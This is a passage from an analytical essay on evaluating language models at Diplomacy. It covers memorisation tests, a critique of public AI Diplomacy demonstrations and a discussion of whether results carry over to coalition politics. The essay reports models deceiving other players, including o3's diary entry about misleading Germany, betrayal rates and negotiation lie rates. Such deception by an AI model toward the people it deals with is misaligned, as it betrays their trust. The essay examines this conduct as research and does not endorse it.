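If people choose three French openings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the model chooses them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the overlap is the sum of the smaller percentages, 50 + 20 + 10 = 80%. The evaluator should repeat this calculation for Fall 1901, grouping games by what happened in the spring.

The comparison mainly identifies openings to examine further. A high overlap doesn't prove recall, because people may prefer an opening for good reasons that a model can work out for itself. Openings that are popular but poor are the most useful to examine, since a model is less likely to arrive at them by reasoning. A low overlap doesn't mean weak play, as Diplodocus showed with its fleet-heavy Germany.

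### Renaming the board

If a model relies on remembered advice about Italy and Austria, it should play differently when the same countries have other names. Current prompts make recall easy. Duffy and colleagues' prompt names the game, and Yao and colleagues use the standard powers, the usual province codes and dates such as "W1901A". A renamed Lepanto opening might look like this:

```
Usual names:  ITALY, Spring 1901    A ROM - APU    F NAP - ION
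New names:    VELOR, Turn 1         A DOL - BRE    F KES - CUL
```

Renaming the provinces doesn't change the connections between them, so a player that reasons from the map has no reason to change its plan. All seven players need the new names, or their messages will reveal the old ones.

The first round of messages is the best place to look for remembered alliances, because no opponent has influenced the models yet. The evaluator can replay that round 100 times with each set of names and count how often Italy proposes joining Austria against Turkey.

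Renaming also makes the text harder to follow and removes ordinary geography, which tells a model that Italy is close to Austria. The test therefore needs a control on a little-known map with real place names. The evaluator picks the plan that the model proposes most often there, then counts it in a fresh set of replays with real and invented names. These results are invented:

| Map and plan | Real names | New names | Drop |
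|---|---|---|---|
| Standard map, Italy and Austria against Turkey | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Little-known map, the model's usual plan | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Evidence of recall = 25 − 5 = 20 points

With 100 replays in each of the four conditions, the 95% interval for the extra drop runs from about 1 to 39 points. An evaluator might decide beforehand to count an extra drop of at least 10 points as evidence of recall, provided the interval excludes zero. This result would narrowly meet that standard. The 25-point drop alone would not be enough evidence of recall, because the new names could have confused the model.

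The choice of new names can also affect play. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, disguised 35 games using numbered terms, everyday words and random strings. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) checked whether a model favours one action because of the letter that labels it. A Diplomacy evaluator should therefore use several sets of names and average the results.

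A model may recognise a game even when it is disguised. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named its game to the models, but they could still have recognised it from the familiar payoffs. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) removed the name of tic-tac-toe and replaced X and O with other letters, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite still named the game in 99.8% of its reasoning summaries.

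The researchers then turned tic-tac-toe into a number game. Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged on a three-by-three grid in which every line adds up to 15. In a harder version, the researchers added 5 to each number and raised the target to 30. Gemini named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries of this version, yet 99.1% of its moves were optimal, compared with 95.6% in the ordinary game. Of the six models tested, only GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS played clearly worse in this version.

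So most of these models didn't depend on the familiar form of the game. Memory may matter more in Diplomacy, though, because a model can't calculate whom to trust in 1901 the way it can calculate a move in tic-tac-toe. The models also wrote more tokens per move under the harder disguises, and with a 30-second limit that extra work could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

An evaluator should therefore search the models' reasoning for the word "Diplomacy" and report the drop separately for games in which it never appears. Models that use tools need a further check, because file names can reveal the game. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, agents repeated the hidden name of their scenario in 20% to 62% of their final reports, depending on the model.

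### New maps and changed rules

Using a variant map rules out openings memorised from the standard map, without disguising the board. According to *No Press Diplomacy*, more than 100 maps exist, for 2 to 17 players. The DipNet collection includes 16,633 games on maps other than the standard one, so the evaluator should choose a map that is rare in the archives or draw a new one. One map may have easier starting positions than another, so it is better to compare the models' rankings across maps than their scores. If one model leads by a wide margin on the standard map but repeatedly loses on new ones, memorised openings are a likely reason.

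Models soon become familiar with even a new map if they carry notes from game to game. In the Chinese variant, each player received up to eight lessons from its earlier games. In one series, the state of Chu became more likely over successive games to invade Qin's home centres through a particular mountain corridor (rank correlation 0.68). The study attributes this to the accumulated notes. A memorisation test should therefore start every game without notes.

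Changing the starting position is simpler than changing the map. *Go-Go-Go* (2026) explains that Chess960 shuffles the back-rank pieces into one of 960 arrangements so that memorised openings no longer help. In Diplomacy, the evaluator could swap a few starting fleets and armies. The names would stay the same, so the prompt would be no harder to read.

Familiarity can also matter a lot in chess. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave models 500 common positions, 500 reached by random moves, and 500 with randomly placed pieces. With little or no reasoning allowed, Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves in 0.2% of the common positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves, and 51.6% of those with randomly placed pieces. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, although nearly half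 of its errors were answers in an unreadable format.

The rules of chess don't change when a position is strange, so the rise in illegal moves suggests that the models relied partly on familiar patterns. The quality of legal moves also fell, but that may be because unusual positions are harder to play. More reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal in all three groups, but the model was still far weaker in the strangest positions. Evaluators should therefore run these tests at the reasoning setting they use in their main games.

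An evaluator can test for a single remembered habit by changing a rule. Suppose the prompt says that Belgium is no longer a supply centre and that Picardy now is. If the model playing France still bargains with England over who gets Belgium's centre, it is probably repeating the usual negotiation from memory. It may also have overlooked the change, so the evaluator should ask in a separate prompt which provinces are centres. If the model answers correctly but still bargains for Belgium's centre, recall is the better explanation. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole games, with rules that deliberately contradict what players would expect.

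Welfare Diplomacy is the nearest existing example in Diplomacy. Mukobi and colleagues consider its lack of skilled human players a drawback, because strong Diplomacy programs have needed human data. But that lack helps in a memorisation test, because models have much less advice to remember. Models also played more peacefully under its rules, so they weren't just replaying ordinary Diplomacy. However, it uses the same map as ordinary Diplomacy, and its rules and code have been public since 2023.

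### Continuing an archived game

The most direct test is to show the model the first few turns of an archived game and ask what each power did next. Correct answers alone don't show memorisation, because people's orders are fairly predictable. DipNet predicted about 61% of them correctly. So the evaluator also needs comparison games between similar players that finished after the model's training data ends. If the model predicts 60% of orders in the old games and 58% in the new ones, it is probably using general knowledge. If it predicts 85% in the old games and 58% in the new ones, that is strong evidence that it memorised the old games.

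In a stricter version of the test, the evaluator gives the model the first half of a long message from the twelve public games and asks for the rest. Thirty words of a joke or excuse are too specific to guess exactly, so even a few perfect completions would show that the model had memorised the text. Failure would prove much less, because a model can retain an article's advice that Italy should work with Austria without being able to reproduce its wording.

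Other researchers need full logs to check a result, but publishing them also gives later models more to learn from. *Age of LLM* deals with this by publishing its replays and keeping the game engine's code private. A Diplomacy evaluator could publish the games on the standard map and keep a few new maps and starting positions secret to test models trained after the logs came out.

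## Judging the public demonstrations

Logs matter most when a striking story has already spread. This happened in June 2025, when Every streamed its AI Diplomacy games on Twitch. *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (Duffy, 2025) reports that 50,000 people watched live. Two claims became especially well known: that OpenAI's o3 won by deceiving the other players, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would not betray anyone, even when it was losing.

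### What Every showed

Seven models played at a time, from a pool of 18 that included three from Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In each negotiation phase, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. Each model also kept a private diary, so the organisers could compare what it told a rival with what it wrote for itself.

Duffy recalls that when the first version of the software gave the models long tables of territories, units and possible moves, games froze and the players took random, often illegal, actions. The team rewrote the tables as plain-text summaries. They then added a 3D map, music and a synthetic narrator because they wanted a benchmark that ordinary people would enjoy watching. They also released the code.

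The number of games they played is harder to establish. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), a news report on the project, puts it at 15. In a newsletter the day after the launch, Every (2025) wrote of "dozens of games" lasting up to 36 hours each. The launch post on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, refers to "countless games". The 15 may be a subset that the team analysed, but a reader can't tell which games a given claim covers. If 18 models shared the seats in 15 games evenly, each would have played about six times.

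The same accounts give the country a model played in only a few cases. In one game, o3 played Italy, Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany and Alibaba's QwQ-32B played England. A screenshot in Duffy's article shows o3 as Italy again, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as France. None of the accounts gives Claude Opus 4's country. This is a serious gap, because Every also noticed that DeepSeek-R1's personality changed with the country it played.

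The prompts are part of the open code, but the team kept revising them. The prompts in Duffy and colleagues' paper, published two months later, tell each model to expand aggressively and may differ from those used in the June games. Repeating a particular game would require the June version of the code and the list of seats.

### What supports each claim

A quoted message shows that a model wrote those words. With the full log, a reader can check the message against the orders and the other conversations to find out whether it was false. Evaluators need to count a behavior over many games to learn how often it happens, and they need a controlled comparison, in which they change one thing, to learn why.

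The most quoted line from the launch is R1's threat, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight," which Every describes as unprompted. The quotation is good evidence that R1 sent the threat. It isn't evidence of deception, because a player that announces an attack and then carries it out has been honest with its victim.

The evidence that o3 lied is better. According to Firstpost, o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to "exploit German collapse". Every describes what may be the same game, in which o3 spent more than 40 game years telling Germany it was an ally while working towards Germany's downfall. A diary entry is stronger evidence than a broken promise because it indicates o3 knew it was misleading its partner. However, both accounts originate with Every's team, the published quotation is only three words long, and Firstpost is careless with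 details, calling o3 "ChatGPT 3.0", which is not the name of any model.

Readers would need a log of the game to interpret another of Every's stories. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, seemed close to winning, o3 led a coalition against it, secretly protected it from elimination, and then won the game. o3 deceived its partners if it promised them attacks that it never meant to make, but it may have merely stopped attacking once Germany was no longer a danger. That would be ordinary play, since a weakened Germany still keeps other rivals busy.

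Firstpost calls o3 the overwhelming winner of the 15 games and mentions one win for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't give o3's total. If o3 played all 15 games against six equally strong opponents, it would win about two on average, and it would win six or more by luck only about 1% of the time. A table of wins and seats could therefore have made the claim solid. The claim is still plausible because o3 later had the highest average in the France benchmark.

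It is unclear whether o3 won *because* it lied. In the closest thing to a controlled test, Duffy and colleagues turned negotiation off and o3 still outscored Kimi-K2, so it can do well without lying. Its deceptions in June may have helped, but it might have won many of the same games without them.

The claim about Claude varies in strength. Every's launch article says Claude "often" chose peace over victory, but the team wrote on Product Hunt that Claude Opus 4 "refused to betray anyone—even when losing", which allows no exceptions.

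Firstpost's account of one game seems to support the claim but also complicates it. Claude (Firstpost doesn't specify the model) began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then o3 persuaded Claude to change sides in the hope of a four-way draw, betrayed it, eliminated it and won. This makes Claude look gullible, but Claude had also left an ally for a better offer. If it had promised to stand by Gemini, it broke its word. The draw may not have been possible, since the only ending given in the rules Every printed for viewers is a win at 18 centres.

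Showing that a model never does something also takes far more evidence than showing that it sometimes does. Suppose Opus 4 played six games and betrayed nobody. A model that betrays an ally in 39% of its games would have about a one-in-twenty chance of betraying nobody in six.

| Claim | Best support in these accounts | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| R1 made an unprompted threat | A quoted message | It happened at least once |
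| o3 knowingly misled an ally | A few words from its diary, reported second-hand | It very probably happened |
| o3 won most often | A summary of 15 games, without o3's number of wins | Plausible, and later tests agree |
| o3 won because it lied | Selected episodes | Weak, since o3 also did well in silence |
| Opus 4 would not betray anyone | The organisers' description | An impression, with no count behind it |

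### How dramatic moments mislead

Twenty game years contain 40 negotiation phases. If all seven players survived and sent all five of their messages in every phase, a game would produce 1,400 messages and fifteen games would produce 21,000. A launch page can't present that many, so the organisers chose a few that people would remember.

Quoting only the best line from each model can make identical models seem to have different personalities. Each model sends about 1,170 messages. If all 18 models were identical and an average of one message in every thousand were a theatrical threat, about 12 models would produce at least one threat by chance and about six would produce none. A writer who quoted the best lines could then describe some models as aggressive and others as peaceful.

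The selection also leaves out games that an evaluator would have to count to find out whether lying goes with winning, those in which a model lied and lost or stayed honest and won. Every's highlights are mostly about o3 lying and winning and Claude cooperating and losing. Players also lose for other reasons. QwQ-32B, for example, wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early, which Every attributes to overthinking.

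Press reports then gave the models personalities based on these episodes. Lacort and Alfaro, in *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, describe Claude Opus 4 as a self-destructive pacifist that upholds Anthropic's safety principles. They also say o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns, but Every's figure was 40 game years, which is at least 80 turns. To their credit, Lacort and Alfaro warn that people project human motives onto these systems. Firstpost compares R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats because of its vivid threats. Supporting that comparison would require evidence that Chinese models threaten more than others do when they play the same countries.

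One genuine case, even a hand-picked one, is enough to show that a language model *can* deceive without being told to, and o3's diary entry is probably such a case. Nobody seems to have told o3 to lie to Germany, but "unprompted" needs some qualification because o3 was playing to win a game famous for betrayal and had a private diary to plan in. The demonstration is good evidence that general-purpose models will deceive under those conditions, but it can't show how often they do.

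### What the later paper tested

The same group's paper reports counts instead of impressions, but mostly for other models. The four models in its promise tracker did not include o3 or Claude Opus 4, so the tracker did not test either of the famous claims from June. Duffy and colleagues list three Claude models among those they evaluated, but their table of scores omits all three.

As the models gained supply centres, they tended to rate everyone else as an enemy, and Opus 4 was the only exception. This is consistent with the view that Opus 4 doesn't turn on its neighbours as it grows, but the ratings are its own opinions and don't show what orders it gave.

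The paper also includes the kind of analysis needed to call R1 aggressive, but only for four other models. Duffy and colleagues ran an emotion classifier, a small program that labels the feeling a text expresses, on each model's messages from 20 games. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small scored below 0.2 for aggression throughout. Qwen3 grew more aggressive as games went on, while Kimi-K2 started high and levelled off around the middle. Running the same analysis on R1 in every seat would show whether the Black Sea threat was typical of its messages or an exception.

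Even a real difference in models' average behaviour may not reliably predict how they behave in a single game. Kimi-K2's betrayal rate stayed close to its average from game to game, but the other three models' rates varied more, even though the tested model always played France. Someone who watched only one of Mistral-Small's more loyal games could have concluded that the model was honest.

The project's best-documented betrayal, also in this paper, is Kimi-K2's invasion of Italy after Italy had met its demands. Duffy and colleagues print the ultimatum, the positions on the board and the diary entry that explains the attack. However, the diary entry doesn't show what Kimi-K2 intended when it made its offer a year and a half earlier. The public accounts of o3's deception of Germany give better evidence of intent, but they document the episode far less thoroughly.

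The judge in the promise tracker was instructed to sort broken promises by motive: pressure, opportunism, a calculated plan or no clear reason. The published betrayal rates don't separate these categories. A breakdown would help readers judge the June stories, because Every called o3's betrayals "perfectly timed", and betrayals like that should mostly fall under calculated plans.

The group has since put a dataset of results online with the paper. If it includes the June games, someone could list every promise that Opus 4 made and check it against the orders.

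### Two pictures of Claude

Two later public results have added to the confusion, and neither has a published method. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* scores 15 models, from 60% for Gemini 3 Pro to 31% for AFM-4.5B, with o3 at 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57%. According to a chart that an X user called sensho posted in late September 2026, Claude models lied most and GPT-6 Astra was far ahead in skill without needing to lie.

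The chart and the June 2025 account of Claude could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. One reason is that they probably describe different models. Anthropic had released several generations of Claude by September 2026, and after changes in training, the later models may not share Opus 4's habits.

The prompts may also have differed, and GPT-5's improvement under aggressive prompting suggests that such differences can matter a lot. Every also found that Claude Sonnet 4 played well without aggressive prompting. This is hard to reconcile with the newsletter's remark, two months earlier, that the Claude models couldn't stop cooperating even when survival required deception.

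A model's statements about its intentions may also depend on how well it is doing. A player that is far ahead can take centres by force and has little reason to lie, while one that is losing to GPT-6 Astra has more reason to invent an excuse or promise help it can't give. If the stronger model seldom needed to lie, as the chart suggests, that might reflect its position on the board more than its honesty.

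Definitions could account for much of the difference. The 2025 claim was about betrayal, which usually means attacking an ally, while the chart is about lying. Claude could lie without betraying anyone, for example by falsely telling Italy that it never saw a message. Summify's *Launching AI Diplomacy*, an automatic summary of an interview with Duffy, describes one model as too nice and quick to agree to draws. That is a third trait, and a model that has it could still lie.

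"Lying most" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the number of lies or the share of messages that are lies. If Claude sends 400 messages, 20 of them lies, and another model sends 100, 10 of them lies, Claude has told twice as many lies but at half the rate.

The easiest check is to score one set of logs under both definitions, since this requires no new games. If Claude still looks loyal under one and dishonest under the other, the two accounts don't conflict. The evaluator can then play the old and new Claude models against the same opponents with the same prompts, if Anthropic still offers Opus 4.

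Critical State Analysis would test the original claim most directly. The evaluator saves a position in which the tested model is losing, has promised to leave an ally alone, and could take that ally's undefended centre. Each model then plays that turn 100 times under a plain prompt and 100 times under one that urges attack. A model that refuses to betray anyone, even when losing, should leave the centre alone nearly every time under both prompts. If Opus 4 left it alone only under the plain prompt, its loyalty in June may have depended on how Every worded the instructions.

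## From the board to real coalition politics

Even a carefully measured betrayal rate only describes what a model did in a board game. People who cite such results usually want to know about real politics, such as whether the model could help form a government or negotiate a treaty. Whether the results apply there depends on how much those tasks have in common with the game.

### How the settings differ

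| | Diplomacy | Forming a cabinet | Passing a budget | Negotiating a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | A fixed total of 34 centres | Ministries and policies | Money and projects | Often a joint gain, such as cleaner air |
| Who can win | One power at most | Every party in the government | Everyone in the majority | Every country that signs |
| Elimination | Yes | Only by voters | Only by voters | Almost never |
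| What players can see | Every unit and centre | Seats, but not each party's lowest terms | Votes, but not each member's lowest terms | Some of each country's resources, few of its limits |
| What enforces a deal | Nothing | The threat of bringing down the government | The law, once it passes | Monitoring and sanctions, if any |
| Who stands behind the player | Nobody | Party members and voters | Party leaders and voters | A government, and often a parliament that must ratify |
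| Side payments | None from outside the map | Posts and local projects | Local projects and votes on other bills | Money, technology and trade |
| Issues | Territory | Dozens | Many | Many |
| Shared future | Until the game ends | Years in office, then more elections | Many later votes | Often decades |

Diplomacy differs most from coalition politics in allowing only one outright winner, whereas parties that govern together all hold office at the same time. Welfare Diplomacy removes the single winner and the fixed total payoff, but its players still aren't accountable to anyone and know when the game will end.

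*Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation* (Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu) quotes a news digest on the talks after Germany's election in September 2005. Gerhard Schröder claimed victory because his Social Democrats were the largest single party, while Angela Merkel claimed the right to govern because her party and its Bavarian ally formed the largest group in parliament. Her talks with the Greens soon failed, and the liberal FDP refused to join Schröder and the Greens. That left a grand coalition of the two biggest groups, but at the end of the month both leaders still insisted on being chancellor.

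Everyone knew how many seats each party had, but that didn't settle who should lead or which parties would work together. Unlike a political party, a Diplomacy player has no manifesto or voters, so it can ally with a recent enemy without explaining itself to anyone.

### Three parties and three powers

Suppose three parties hold 45, 35 and 20 of a parliament's 100 seats. Each needs exactly one partner for a majority. Political scientists have several theories about which two parties will govern and how they will share the ministries.

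William Riker's 1962 size principle is that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger", as quoted on Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* page. Extra members would only want a share of the prize. Any pair of parties here needs both members for a majority, but the parties with 35 and 20 seats have the smallest majority, at 55 seats. Riker's principle therefore favours that pair, which leaves the largest party in opposition.

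William Gamson's 1961 theory concerns how a coalition divides what it wins. In the game he studied, as Le Breton, Ortuño-Ortin and Weber describe it, each member of the winning coalition receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. Applied to cabinets, this became Gamson's law, under which a party's share of the ministries equals its share of the government's seats. The party with 35 seats would get 64% of the ministries with the small party but only 44% with the large one. The small party would also get a slightly larger share with the 35-seat party than with the large one, so Gamson's law points to the same coalition as Riker's principle.

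David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model gives the advantage to whoever makes the offer. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. A random draw picks one party to propose a division.
2. The parties vote at once, without amendments. If a majority accepts, the game ends.
3. If not, another random draw picks a proposer, and the parties value anything they receive after this delay a little less.

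Before a new draw, each party can expect a third of the total on average. A party will therefore accept δ/3 now, where δ is the present value of one point received a round later. The proposer needs only one partner, so it pays δ/3 once and keeps the rest:

Proposer's share = 1 − δ/3

If the players don't discount delayed payoffs, δ is 1 and the proposer keeps two-thirds. If δ is 0.9, the proposer keeps 70%. According to the online notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, the proposer in a legislature with an odd number *n* of equal members has to give shares to (n − 1)/2 others and keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n). The proposer's share is always at least half.

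| Coalition | Gamson's law | Baron–Ferejohn, larger party proposes | Baron–Ferejohn, smaller party proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 35 seats | 56% and 44% | 67% and 33% | 33% and 67% |
| 45 and 20 seats | 69% and 31% | 67% and 33% | 33% and 67% |
| 35 and 20 seats | 64% and 36% | 67% and 33% | 33% and 67% |

The last two columns never change because the number of seats matters here only in determining which pairs have a majority. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in *Legislative Bargaining*, extended the model to players with unequal votes and found that power is proportional to voting weight. But the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions as 45, 35 and 20 are 1, 1 and 1, so by that measure the three parties are equally strong.

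Real coalitions divide ministries more in line with Gamson's law. Laver and colleagues plotted parties' shares of ministries in three-party parliaments and found them close to Gamson's proportions and far from a split of two-thirds to one-third. Parties that led the talks got no more than partners of the same size. Riker's principle also fits poorly, since only 143 of the 329 governments in their data were minimum winning coalitions.

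People in a laboratory behave differently again. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had them play a version of Baron and Ferejohn's game, and proposers took more than their partners. When the rules allowed no amendments, play also moved towards minimum winning coalitions. So even when people played a game designed to represent a legislature, they did not reproduce what happens in cabinets. Diplomacy is a much looser representation, and its players here are language models.

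In a Diplomacy game with nearly the same proportions, France might have 15 centres, Germany 12 and England 7. Germany and England hold 19 between them, but a single power must hold 18 to win, so their alliance can only keep France from reaching that number.

England is also in a weaker position than the party with 20 seats. That party can trade its votes to the largest one for years in office. If England helps France take three centres from Germany, France wins outright and England gets nothing under draw-size or sum-of-squares scoring. France can't promise England part of the victory because the rules give France no way to share it.

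Success can also break up a Diplomacy alliance. If Germany takes three centres from France to reach 15, it becomes the main threat to its ally England. But parties in a parliament keep the same number of seats until the next election. Location also matters in Diplomacy, because England's units are useful only where they can reach, while a seat in parliament counts equally in every vote.

A model that always joined the weaker side against the leader would often do well on the board. In the parliament, the same habit would gain the smallest party about five percentage points of the ministries under Gamson's law. But if that party agreed with the largest party on most issues, it might give up more in policy than it gained in ministries.

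### Would the skill carry over?

The best argument that skill at Diplomacy would carry over to real coalition politics is that negotiators face similar problems in both before they reach a deal. France has to infer what Germany wants from what Germany says, although Germany has reasons to hide it. Merkel and Schröder had to do the same with the smaller parties. Because nothing enforces a promise in Diplomacy, France also has to propose something that Germany will still want to do when it writes its orders. Countries negotiating a climate treaty face a similar problem, since nobody can easily force a large country to cut its emissions. Timing also matters in both settings. An offer to Germany is more useful before Germany has committed itself to England.

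Diplomacy's talks also resemble real negotiations in form. Benac and colleagues interviewed humanitarian negotiators and studied accounts of COP30, the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. They describe agreements that grew out of repeated talks between pairs and small groups, where it mattered whom a negotiator approached first. Diplomacy has 21 private channels, one for each pair of players, so players also choose whom to approach first every turn.

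General language models also show some transfer of skill, since o3 and Kimi-K2 can bargain in Diplomacy without special training. That ability probably extends beyond the game.

The case against is that behaviour that helps on the board can do harm elsewhere. France has good reason to hide how much it wants Belgium, because Germany could use the information against it. But in cabinet talks, a party that cares most about schools and a party that cares most about taxes can both gain by saying so. A good Diplomacy player also knows when to leave an alliance. But if a party brings down its own government, even at the best moment, its voters may punish it at the election, and it may need the same partners again afterwards.

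Diplomacy also leaves out a large part of a real negotiator's job, which is persuading their own side to accept the deal. Finding the right partners may not be enough to reach a deal, either. In the trust experiment, models identified the saboteur but still failed to agree.

Modest transfer from these games to real coalition politics is plausible, but the argument for it is based on the similarity between the two, and few studies have measured anything relevant.

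### What the existing evidence can support

Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between Game Score and Chatbot Arena ratings across only 12 models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong.

Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence about coalition skill, because the most likely common cause is general ability. A capable model reads a long prompt more accurately, writes more valid orders and plans further ahead, whether or not it is good at working with allies.

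Most of the correlation comes from a gap between two groups. The five models with ratings of 1396 or more averaged 39.2 points, and the seven rated between 1316 and 1349 averaged 33.5. Among those seven, higher-rated models tended to score lower (r = −0.53), though with so few models, that could easily be chance. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest rating of all 12 but scored nearly nine points more than Gemma-3-12B. Something besides chatbot quality affects the scores, possibly diplomacy, map-reading or a habit of expanding.

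Two tests can also correlate only because both depend on general ability. Suppose Diplomacy scores and success at forming cabinets each correlate at 0.65 with general ability. They would then correlate with each other at about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65), even if no coalition skill carried over from the game to real politics.

Benac and colleagues' March 2026 benchmark comes closer to real negotiation, but less close than its title suggests, because its data are position papers from an exercise in which participants played countries in climate talks. GPT-5.2 extracted each country's goals and possible actions from the papers and estimated how strongly each country supported or opposed every goal. The resulting games have 22 players, 45 goals and about 200 rounds.

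In each round, one player picks a partner and proposes a few commitments that neither can later withdraw. The partner accepts if it expects to be no worse off. The players are programs, not language models. They exchange no messages and know one another's preferences exactly, so the task is to judge what an unfinished set of commitments is worth. Benac and colleagues compared several rules for doing this, both in the climate games and in invented ones where the players' interests often conflict. The table shows how much each rule changed the players' total payoff compared with no negotiation:

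| Rule for judging a deal | Climate games | Invented games, mostly gains | Invented games, mostly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the payoff so far | +18.9 | +46.9 | +5.7 |
| Assume the goals you want will happen anyway | −82.7 | −260.5 | +12.4 |
| Assume others will carry out credible threats | +26.6 | +53.7 | −185.8 |

The second rule makes a player cautious because it is based only on what the player might lose from a deal. This protects the player from a "poison pill", as when a partner offers a joint project worth 30 points to each side, bundled with a concession that takes 25 points from the player. Accepting would gain the player 5 points, but the player could refuse and probably get the project later without the concession. The same caution is disastrous when most deals are beneficial.

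There were only five climate games, all generated from the same papers, so the gap between 26.6 and 18.9 could be chance. The reversal in the invented games is more important, because the second and third rules swapped places when only the payoffs changed, and Diplomacy differs from treaty talks in much more than payoffs. A language model might adapt to the change, which these simple rules can't do, but an evaluator would have to test that.

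Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated real coalition talks in *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*. They compared nearly 19,000 manifesto statements with the coalition agreements that followed in six European countries. They had models negotiate as pairs of parties and measured how well the results predicted which pledges survived. GPT-3.5 averaged 46.5 out of 100 across the 12 parties when it negotiated and 45.7 when it predicted the outcome without negotiating. The simulated bargaining added almost nothing, even though the negotiating agents received feedback on how closely their results matched the real ones.

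In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the 2019 talks between the three parties that formed the Flemish government. They trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 on each party's manifesto because ordinary chat models are too agreeable to hold a partisan position. Of the provisions in the simulated agreements, 9.9% fully matched the real agreement and another 35.9% partly matched it. They did not compare these results with predictions made from the manifestos alone, so the negotiation may have contributed little here too. Gemma 3 was also released years after the real agreement, and its training data may have included it.

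The largest party, N-VA, had 50% of the coalition's seats and 40% of the measured influence over policy. But the broker that drafted the agreement ran on N-VA's model, which the researchers chose after an untuned broker had favoured moderate parties. They also fixed the coalition's membership beforehand, so the simulation left out the part of the process most like Diplomacy, choosing partners. Van Mulders and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits voters, the media and federal politics.

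*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models with MBA students in two-party business negotiations, so nobody had to choose a partner or hold a coalition together. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains when haggling over the price of a property. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's share. The lie rates are more relevant to Diplomacy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 23.3% in negotiations with several issues and 50.4% when only the price was at stake. Diplomacy, like a price negotiation, has a fixed total to divide, so its lie rates may overstate how much a model would lie in cabinet or treaty talks.

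### A study that would test transfer

A proper test would have the same models play Diplomacy and several coalition tasks that differ from it in known ways:

| Task | Total payoff | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Three-party division | Fixed | Divide 100 points in the parliament of 45, 35 and 20 seats |
| Finding the weaker partner | Fixed | Work out who would accept less if talks continued |
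| Cabinet formation | Depends on the deal | Choose partners, trade policies and win approval from party members |
| Treaty talks | Depends on the deal | Build an agreement among many countries with private goals |

The second task could follow *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), in which bargaining lasts at most three rounds. Alice needs a partner, and Carol is almost always in a weaker bargaining position than Bob because she can expect nothing if the first proposal fails. A player who can't work this out may offer more than necessary, or offer something to everyone, so a generous offer doesn't prove that the player is cooperative. For the treaty task, the evaluator could use Benac and colleagues' game generator, but keep each player's goals private and let the models negotiate in words.

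The measure from Diplomacy should be how much a model gains from talking, taken from the four-cell experiment that separates messages from orders. Game Score would mix in too much tactical skill. General ability needs its own measure, preferably an average of several tests of reasoning, planning and long-document reading that involve no negotiation. The evaluator can then remove its influence with a partial correlation:

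r(D, C without G) = (r_DC − r_DG × r_CG) / √((1 − r_DG²) × (1 − r_CG²))

If the Diplomacy measure and the coalition score correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.65 with general ability, the correlation between them falls to only 0.13 after controlling for general ability. A single rating such as Chatbot Arena's isn't enough for this control, because an imperfect measure of general ability would remove only part of its effect.

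Twelve models are too few, because they would give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation only if it were about 0.76 or higher. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 models, and ruling out one of 0.3 takes about 44, even if the observed value is zero. Agent Island included 49 models, so samples of this size are feasible, but several versions of one company's model don't count as fully independent evidence.

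Each model also has to play enough games. If luck accounts for 40% of the variation in Diplomacy scores and 30% in coalition scores, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.32, and the study would need more than 70 models to detect it.

The researchers should publish their predictions and analysis code before the first game. One reasonable set would be:

- Models that gain more from talking in Diplomacy do better on the coalition tasks, after the correction for general ability.
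- The relationship is stronger for the three-party division than for treaty talks, because the division also has a fixed total.
- Diplomacy predicts coalition results better than it predicts results in a two-party price negotiation or Clocktower Bench, where nobody chooses their partners.

If the last prediction failed, Diplomacy would probably be measuring general skill at conversation games. If only the first task showed a relationship, an evaluator could use Diplomacy to predict how a model divides a fixed prize, but not how it builds a treaty.

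People should also play all the tasks, among themselves and at tables with models. A test with about 100 participants, some of them experienced Diplomacy players, would show whether skill at the game predicts coalition results in humans after the same correction. If it doesn't, there is less reason to expect it to in models. The human scores would also provide a baseline, because a model that beats 40 other models at treaty talks could still do worse than a student who has never negotiated.
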